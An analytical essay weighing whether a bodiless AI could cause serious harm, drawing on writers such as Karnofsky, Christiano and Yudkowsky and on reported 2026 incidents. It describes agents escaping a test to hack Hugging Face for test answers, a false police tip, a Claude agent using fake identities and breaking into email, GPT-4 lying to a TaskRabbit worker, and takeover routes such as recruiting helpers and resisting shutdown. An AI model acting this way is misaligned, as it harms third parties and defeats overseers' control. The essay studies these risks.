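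In RAND's scenarios, the AI has to hide its plans from people who could still stop it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that humans would lose control before any killing began, and that the AI would then have no reason to hurry. It adds that past genocides show how easily whoever controls a population can kill it, even with simple technology. If events came in that order, the physical obstacles that RAND identified would delay the deaths but not the loss of control.

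### The limits of thinking

An AI that lacked suitable tools might try to invent new ones. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks people greatly overestimate how fast this could go. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) used the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing on February 12, 2045, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

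Kelly was responding to a scenario in which such an AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to several laboratories, and within two days has the parts for a machine that can build more advanced machines. He objected that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because they don't contain the necessary data, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer simulation of a cell could run very fast, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which grow at their own speed. In a later essay, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions for which he saw no evidence, including that superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

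Part of the scenario that Kelly rejected has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins quickly and accurately, and work on it won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Its success counts against Kelly's argument because it shows that existing data can contain important answers that people have missed, but people still had to collect that data.

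Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and the scenario's. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use once there are more of them than planes. He lists five things that could similarly hold back a very intelligent AI:

| Limit | Example | How AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals can take months | Find faster experiments that don't need live animals |
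| Lack of data | Physicists can't choose between theories without better measurements | Help build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| Human constraints | Clinical trials must follow legal rules | Help improve the trial system |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them. The time AI saves depends partly on whether experiments must be done in sequence. Suppose a project needs ten animal experiments that take three months each. If each depends on the result of the last, the project takes two and a half years, however fast the AI is. If they are independent and there are enough laboratories, they can all finish in three months.

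Amodei believes many important discoveries in biology are independent, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Most of that delay came from a missing idea. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* goes further, doubting that anyone can be confident that AI couldn't speed up or avoid most of the limits on the list.

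Kelly and Amodei wrote mainly about useful inventions, and their points apply less well to harm. A new drug has to work safely in a body that nobody fully understands, whereas an attacker can use existing technology. Slow experiments therefore delay new weapons much more than the misuse of old ones. Amodei also acknowledges that human constraints hold back only an AI that respects them. He notes that an AI with human values wouldn't want to break laws or hurt people, but that one without such values raises the question of risk again.

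Amodei doesn't accept the strong form of the argument. The "powerful AI" he describes has no body but can direct people. He repeats that description in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about AI's dangers, and says this is the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him.

### Skills that are hard to learn from text

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't fully write down. A protocol might tell a technician to stir a mixture until it looks right, but only someone who has made it before knows what "right" looks like. An AI could have read every published paper and still give its helpers instructions that failed. If they had to learn by trial and error, each mistake would use up time and materials and might attract attention.

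The same problem occurs outside laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in organizations is unwritten. They expect that AI will have to learn from experience in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization, which would slow it down.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject this reasoning for biological weapons. They argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security by counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their cases include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and they also discuss earlier efforts to document the steps for producing viruses.

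The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult practical work without a professional team. It doesn't show how often people fail, and making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses. But AI does weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, because it can look at a photograph of a beginner's failed attempt and suggest a correction, which a textbook can't do. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to expect some delay, but not a good reason to expect a long one.

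### Intelligence and power

While the obstacles so far concern what AI could do with the physical means it had, Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on whether it would get them at all. They argue that people today have far more power over their surroundings than their ancestors did, with almost the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor split the fear of losing control into two steps, in which more capable AI first gains more power and then escapes human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure powerful AI has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first step, by limiting what AI systems can reach and monitoring what they do.

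They expect ordinary business practice to help, because organizations don't give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of something important.

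They also expect adoption to be slow, as it was for earlier technologies. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Learning in the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing on real roads.

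These are good reasons to think that AI will transform the whole economy slowly, but weaker reasons to think that an AI would wait long for dangerous access, since it wouldn't need access to the whole economy. Hospitals and insurers may be cautious while AI companies let their own models write and run most of their code. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. Armies control many of the most dangerous machines, and fear of a rival can push them to adopt new technology quickly.

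Step-by-step testing could also fail if an AI that wanted power behaved well in every early test and changed its behavior once it had enough access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They think defenders will have important advantages, including better AI tools for detecting deception and the ability to examine a system from the inside. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their optimism is reasonable if detection keeps up with deception, but they wrote about AI that falls well short of superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined.

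Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, raised similar doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because his society has stored up other people's discoveries and lets him use them.

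Grace thinks that even within one society, intelligence gives people only a modest advantage. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the 20th century, worked on the Manhattan Project, but it still took a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb.

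If people get most of their power from society, an AI's power, and therefore the danger it poses, will depend mostly on what society lets it do. People could refuse to give it property, legal rights or positions of authority. The money it earned would normally go to its owners. Companies might also choose a slightly less capable human they trust over an AI.

Grace was writing about systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". A superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it would surpass humans by much more, and a company could run many copies of it. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI will be able to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, a hundred times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Grace agrees that quantity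 matters, and thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilizations could probably take over.

Most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories. Extra thinking could have improved their plans, but it couldn't have replaced the physical work. A very large number of AI copies would overcome most of Grace's doubts about individual intelligence, but they would still be short of physical means. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

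People might also give AI control for bad reasons. Grace imagines AI systems that have no property or votes but speak so movingly about their own suffering that people are constantly tempted to give them power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction matters a great deal because an AI without robots needs human help. But people might not see helping the AI as against their interests. For example, a contractor who receives a fair price for an ordinary-looking job has no reason to refuse it.

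### Dependence on human maintenance

The last of RAND's four requirements also suggests a reason an AI might choose not to attack. AI needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people supply all of them. Chip production alone depends on specialized factories and suppliers in many countries. The Sociable reports that in RAND's pandemic scenario, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

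RAND treats the ability to survive without human maintainers as something an AI would need to finish wiping out humanity. Dependence on maintainers could also affect whether an AI tries. An AI that wanted to keep operating, or had long-term goals that required it to, would ruin its own plans by killing the people who kept it running. It would do better to wait until robots could replace them.

This reason for restraint depends on the AI's goals. An AI that could achieve its goal in a week might not need its data center to be working a month later, and the same could be true of an AI carrying out a terrorist's instructions. An AI might also overestimate how long its equipment would last. Even an AI that could otherwise wait might make a risky attempt now if its developer planned to replace it in six months with a successor that had different goals, because it would have no chance later.

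An AI's dependence on human workers also protects people's lives better than their freedom. An occupying army that needs local engineers to run the power stations has a reason to keep them alive and at work, but it doesn't have to let them choose the government. An AI that needed human maintainers could likewise take political control, so its dependence would rule out early mass killing but not a takeover.

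The protection would also weaken as machines learned to do maintenance work, as happens in *AI 2027*. The delay could be shorter if companies had already sold many capable robots for other purposes. A RAND paper warns of a possible future in which a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

### Which premise carries the conclusion

"Physical means" includes anything through which AI can change the material world, so the second premise is true almost by definition and therefore uninformative. The claim that AI needs robots is a different, stronger one.

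The first premise could also mean either that serious harm involves some physical change or that it requires a large amount of physical work that the AI can't easily get others to do. Nearly every serious harm involves some physical change, but the change that the AI has to make may be tiny, such as a signal that opens a valve. The argument therefore works only if the premise has the second meaning. RAND's study supports that version for extinction. It doesn't hold for an AI takeover as Paul Christiano defines it, since a takeover depends on who makes the decisions and could happen without physical destruction.

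The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which combines three claims. Robots that can do most human work are scarce, but weapons, chemical plants and laboratories are not. Building things is slow, but that delays an AI only if it needs new things. If it can use what already exists, the delay depends on the people in charge not acting for it, whether knowingly or by mistake. This last claim is the most important to the argument, and it is more about human behavior than about machines. RAND's third requirement, the ability to persuade and deceive people, concerns the same issue.

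Even if all the premises are true, they don't show how long the delay would be. If an AI needs certain physical means to cause some harm, then

delay = date the means become available − date of the capability

or zero if the means are available first. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2029 and robots that could replace its human maintainers arrive in 2036. The gap is seven years. If the same robots arrive in 2036 but superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2045, there is no gap at all.

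People who expect superintelligence by 2030 therefore have more reason to expect a delay before serious harm than people who expect it in the 2040s, when capable robots might already be common. But a superintelligence could shorten that delay by helping to design robots, plan factories and persuade investors to pay for them.

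## The case that AI can do serious harm without a body

The argument for delay depends mostly on people refusing to act for an AI and keeping it away from machines that already exist. Several writers reply that an AI on the internet would have more ways to get things done than people could block. They first made this case with thought experiments, but by the end of 2026 there were real break-ins, deceptions and persuasion experiments to compare it with.

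### Who makes the argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They answer the objection that AI lacks a body in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the book's website. They argue that an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet isn't really trapped on its owner's servers. It could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. Online, it could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do.

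Some people compare an AI without a body to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Those bosses show that someone who can only communicate can still direct violence. But a jailed boss already has an organization, whose members know him and fear what he can do to them. An AI would have to start with strangers, though it could contact far more people than he could.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doesn't think the danger requires superintelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and argues that numbers alone would make it dangerous. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then provide

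10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine as many highly skilled humans as there are AIs in his scenario, living on another planet and trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about AIs without bodies. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks online access is harmless in itself, but it assumes that the attackers are hugely numerous and share an aim. Karnofsky acknowledges that he assumes the shared aim, because he is asking only whether such an attack could succeed.

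AI is getting closer to matching a remote worker. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Paul Christiano's account of a Center for AI Safety benchmark made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. He said that AI did around 40% of them acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier.

Christiano gave his version of the argument in his second Hinton Lecture, on November 10, 2026. He thinks AI systems much stronger than today's would have advantages over humanity in four areas: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that, judging by progress since 2018, he thinks there could be billions of AIs in four years that outperform the best humans at everything.

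### Computer networks

Of the four, hacking has the best evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step attacks.

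A real attack followed in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It ran them as agents, which work through many steps on their own, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents gained internet access that they were not supposed to have. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to look for them.

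| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
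| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems Hugging Face uses to process datasets, according to OpenAI's later technical report. They gained the equivalent of administrator control over one computer cluster, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also got into accounts on other companies' services and attacked one of those services.

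Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by removing the agents' access, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing its credentials. It also informed the police. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI had found no other incident as severe.

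The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break out of a test and into another organization without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence that they can cause physical harm, since the agents took data and hurt nobody. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. That is only partly reassuring, because companies have to test a new model without some of those safeguards to measure its full hacking ability.

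The day before its announcement, OpenAI said it had paused another unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an escape the same month and that Meta disclosed a hack by one of its agents in early August. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the models were amoral rather than evil and were just trying to complete their goals.

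### Ordinary websites

An AI can also affect people through websites it doesn't need to hack. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it met one.

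In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so an AI can put a false statement into a public system without being anywhere near superintelligent. A believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. But people can send false tips just as easily, and police forces already have ways to deal with them. An AI would be a new kind of problem if it sent thousands of different, plausible tips, and this case doesn't show how well the police would cope with that.

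Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. It had a commercial reason to say so, since it sold shares to the public six weeks later, but it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It is more worrying that, although the police filter worked on the day, the company that ran the model took two months to find out what the model had done.

### Persuasion

An AI that can't do something on a website might still persuade a person to do it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

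The donation result matters more here because participants acted, rather than only reporting a new opinion. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It doesn't refute that expectation, since giving to a good cause may not be against the donor's interests. Helping an AI escape its owners' control is a much bigger request than a donation, and most people would know it was wrong.

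Hidden persuasion was much less effective than open persuasion in an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). The 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

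Some of the gap may arise because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Even so, the result counts against the idea that an AI could secretly win over a whole population through everyday conversations. An AI that argued openly would have more effect, but people would know what it was arguing for, and opponents could answer it.

Christiano's political argument depends less on changing the average person's mind. He thinks an AI could recruit human allies or exploit existing conflicts, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Two rival companies, or a government and its opposition, might each accept an AI's help against the other without wanting the AI to take control. Neither experiment tests this, because both measured AI's effects on individuals, not on organizations that distrust each other.

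### People as AI's hands

An AI could get people to do physical work for it by paying them, deceiving them or winning them over, and these methods would take different amounts of persuasion.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early case of an AI getting a person to do a paid errand. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit and asked for help with an online puzzle designed to keep out software. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help, so the test shows that a stranger would do a small job for an AI, but not that GPT-4 could have arranged it alone.

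Yudkowsky and Soares give two later examples from outside such tests. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and a language model's output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that AI can get people to gather in a real place, but attending an event takes little effort and breaks no law.

Harder jobs are more difficult to supervise, because an AI with no body can't easily check whether a contractor has built a machine correctly or just sent a convincing photograph. It could hire a second person to inspect the work, but then it would have to trust the inspector. People who run companies from abroad have the same problem and often manage it, though they can visit the site or take a dishonest contractor to court.

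A Claude agent also used deception in a recent UK AI Security Institute evaluation, where it tried to get malicious code into a software project on GitHub. One of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, stood in its way. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent hid evidence of what it had done and posed as a second person, a user of the software, to make its request look reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Egan reports that nobody had prompted the model to use fake identities.

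Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim for total control. In the GitHub case, an agent did treat a human as an obstacle, but its deception was meant to finish an assigned task, not to advance any wider plan.

Large-scale recruitment would also put the AI at risk of exposure, because each person it contacts might report it. Suppose it asks strangers to do something suspicious, and that one in 100 agrees and one in 100 reports it. To get three helpers, it would have to ask about 300 people. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An AI that chose its targets well could improve those odds, and a report would matter only if someone took it seriously.

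Some people might help an AI without being deceived. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-4o wasn't trying to build a following, and they expect that a smarter AI would be much more successful if it tried. Karnofsky adds that an AI might make sincere offers, such as promising to treat its helpers better once it is in charge. We don't know how many people would accept. The GPT-4o protest is a poor guide because campaigning for a favorite chatbot is legal and takes little effort.

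### Robots and laboratories

People might also give AI direct control of machines. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to do this because it is useful, and thinks AI could eventually operate large numbers of robots, vehicles and military drones. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI company might proudly put its AI in charge of a fleet of robots. An AI could also take control of machines by hacking them or deceiving their operators.

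Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a much smarter AI could do more with existing robots without waiting for new factories, though the number of robots would still limit it. None of the 2026 incidents above involved an AI taking over robots or drones. The evidence that AI can break into computer systems makes such a takeover more plausible, but a robot company's network may be better or worse protected than Hugging Face's was.

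The claim about new weapons has the least public evidence behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence could plausibly do without robots and need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". RAND's study suggests it would need more human help than that, because some communities would isolate themselves.

The number of assistants matters because each could refuse, make mistakes or tell someone, as could the people who run the laboratory or supply its materials. An AI might find two people who were willing or didn't understand what they were doing, but keeping the work secret would be far harder if it needed two hundred. Better instructions would reduce the number of people and the skill they needed, but nobody can measure how far a superintelligence could reduce either until one exists. Until AI can run a laboratory by itself, this channel depends on people as much as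 the others do.

### Whether the channels add up

Software can affect things outside its own computer. AI agents have broken into a company, sent a false statement to the police and lied to a software maintainer. These incidents don't establish whether such actions could add up to a catastrophe, and neither does the large number of options an AI has.

Suppose an AI has five channels, each with a 20% chance of success, and needs only one to work. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it instead has a five-step plan in which each step has an 80% chance of working and all of them must work, its chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Doing some damage is more like the first case, while taking over a country is more like the second, because the AI would have to gain resources, keep them, stay hidden and overcome whoever tried to stop it.

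These calculations assume that each step succeeds or fails independently, which is unrealistic. An AI skilled enough for one step is probably skilled enough for several, so a long plan could have more than a 33% chance of working. But if any part were discovered, the whole plan could end.

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in August that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. That is a fair description of break-ins. But an AI that needs months to gather resources in secret must avoid detection throughout, and people need to catch it only once, provided they do so in time and agree on what to do next.

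The argument also depends on AIs working together. In the Hugging Face incident, agents in separate tests exchanged messages, tools and stolen credentials, which OpenAI hadn't intended. This is evidence that AI agents can start cooperating without instructions. Karnofsky assumes that AIs with different jobs and owners would unite against people. The incident doesn't show this, because the agents had similar tasks and all benefited from sharing.

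The agents at OpenAI ended up with full control over their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the same kind of incident would be far more serious with a much stronger model, which he calls "GPT-10". He argues that if a future model took over a company's systems in the same way, the company might not be able to afford to undo it, or might not survive the attempt. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this could grow into a takeover, because an AI that had seized control of its own grading might seize more control to keep it.

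Mowshowitz also expects many people to doubt this step, and he lists ways in which such an incident could end well. The AI might get its high score and not seek further control. It might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while the damage was still easy to repair. In July the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, and people stopped them. A stronger model's actions in the same situation would depend on the goals it picks up in training, and its lack of a body would make little difference to them.

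In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae, and called the figures personal judgments.

### Noticing, refusing and switching off

People who are less worried reply that humans will see what an AI is doing, refuse to help it and turn it off. All three happened in 2026. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the agents out, the Philadelphia police ignored the false tip, and OpenAI deactivated its research model.

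AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's monitoring system used a language model to pick out the signs of the attack. The company then had AI agents examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

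People did notice the incident and respond, but only after the agents had got what they could. OpenAI's staff had a warning on June 27, decided they didn't need to stop the test, and restarted testing two days after taking a compromised service offline. Agents reached the internet on July 8, and OpenAI took 11 days to detect it. By then the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for almost a week.

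This record also leaves out any incident that nobody has discovered, including any in which an AI successfully hid its actions, so it can't show how often detection works. Tests have a similar weakness. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants.

Christiano's main reply is that switching AI off is harder than it sounds. A company can easily end a single test by stopping the computers it runs on. He is more concerned about a government trying to shut down AI systems that many people use. He said an AI could "create confusion about what is happening", until an ordinary person couldn't tell whether the AI was out of control or a government or technology company was abusing it. People who believed it was being abused might resist the shutdown.

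Something similar happened briefly in July, although there is no sign that any AI was trying to cause it. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know whose model was responsible, or whether the model was a commercial system or one anyone could download. OpenAI supplied the answer within days. It had good reason to cooperate, and the two companies agreed on the basic facts. In a political crisis, people might not believe the company or the government, even if one of them was telling the truth.

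Competition would also make it hard to stop using AI, because countries and companies that stop may fall behind those that don't. BetaKit reports that Christiano sees this as a risk in itself. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is for the United States to decide that further development is unsafe after a rival country has already obtained the technology.

Karnofsky thinks AIs could also make themselves physically harder to switch off. They would need computers in a place that people couldn't or wouldn't shut down. A human ally might own the property so that it looked like an ordinary business to the authorities, or the AIs might deceive the company whose computers they already run on. Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative. He thinks such a base could eventually become strong enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

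His figures suggest how large such a base would have to be. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, can run ten of the copies he describes.

| Copies running | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 300 million | 30 million | 30 gigawatts |

An operation the size of the first row could pass for an ordinary business customer. One the size of the last row would use about as much electricity as New York State does at its peak, which nobody could hide. Newer chips and better algorithms would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot, but a secret base would probably still hold far fewer AIs than the population that makes Karnofsky's argument alarming. Hundreds of millions of AIs would have to run on computers that companies and governments knew about. They would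 be safe from shutdown only if the computers' owners didn't realize what the AIs were doing or didn't want to stop them.

Owners may well not want to. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, where there are warning signs but people can turn from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Christiano also worries about speed, because he thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months.

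OpenAI did impose stricter controls after the July attack, even though it said they would slow its research. But on June 27, when stopping would have meant losing one test, its staff let the test go on. Stopping an AI that hospitals, banks and armies relied on would be far more disruptive, and the people responsible might have evidence no clearer than that first alert.

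## How quickly AI could gain robots and factories

If a superintelligence needed robots to cause its worst harm, the delay would depend on how many suitable ones already existed and how fast people or other robots could build more. In late 2026 the world has millions of industrial robots, but very few can do varied physical work. AI is quickly getting better at controlling robots, while factories and their suppliers grow more slowly.

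### Robots in use today

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2018, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

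Most of these machines would be of limited use to an AI that hijacked them. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines built for a single purpose, such as assembly or sorting. An AI controlling a welding arm could ruin cars or injure someone nearby, but it couldn't send the arm to repair a power line.

Humanoid robots are more flexible in principle, because they can move around buildings designed for people. Estimates of the number made or sold in 2025 range from about 7,000 to 16,000. The lower figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics, as reported in Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026), and covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional work. The higher figure comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain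 and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, and covers humanoids in general.

Global shipments of humanoid robots have since grown quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of September, the total for the year had passed 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

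Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or producing training data, and only 18%, about 4,000 machines, went into manufacturing and warehouses. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a different count, from Smart Analytics Global, in which industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70%. Overlapping categories may explain part of the difference, since a robot hired to dance in a shopping center is both commercial and entertainment.

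Even in factories, companies are mostly still experimenting with humanoids. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said carmakers were testing them in single- or double-digit numbers per plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. Forecasts of humanoid shipments in 2030 range from about 510,000 (IDC, 2026) to 1.2 million (Bank of America).

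Even without humanoid robots, other machines are already numerous or dangerous enough to matter. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16 million drones in 2025. The war in Ukraine drove output of small drones flown by video link to more than 2 million a year. Production began in workshops, without conventional factories. An AI that gained control of armed drones could immediately use them to kill people.

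AI could also act physically through automated laboratories, which already exist. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that such a laboratory could make and release hazardous compounds by accident, on purpose or on command. They mention laboratories only briefly, however, and they are starting a research group on the safety of robots and other physical AI, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the field. There is much less public evidence about how much of a dangerous project an automated laboratory could complete without human help than there is about robots.

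### What the best robots can do

The best results come from "foundation models", AI systems that learn from large and varied datasets and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. In September 2026 the American company Figure reported that humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model had completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had never been in. The tasks included making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a version without Figure's data on human behavior completed 9%.

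That is a big improvement, but still far from dependable. A robot with only one attempt at each of five such tasks in a row would complete all five about 6% of the time (0.56⁵). Jobs in a power station or chip factory often have many more steps, and some mistakes there can't be undone.

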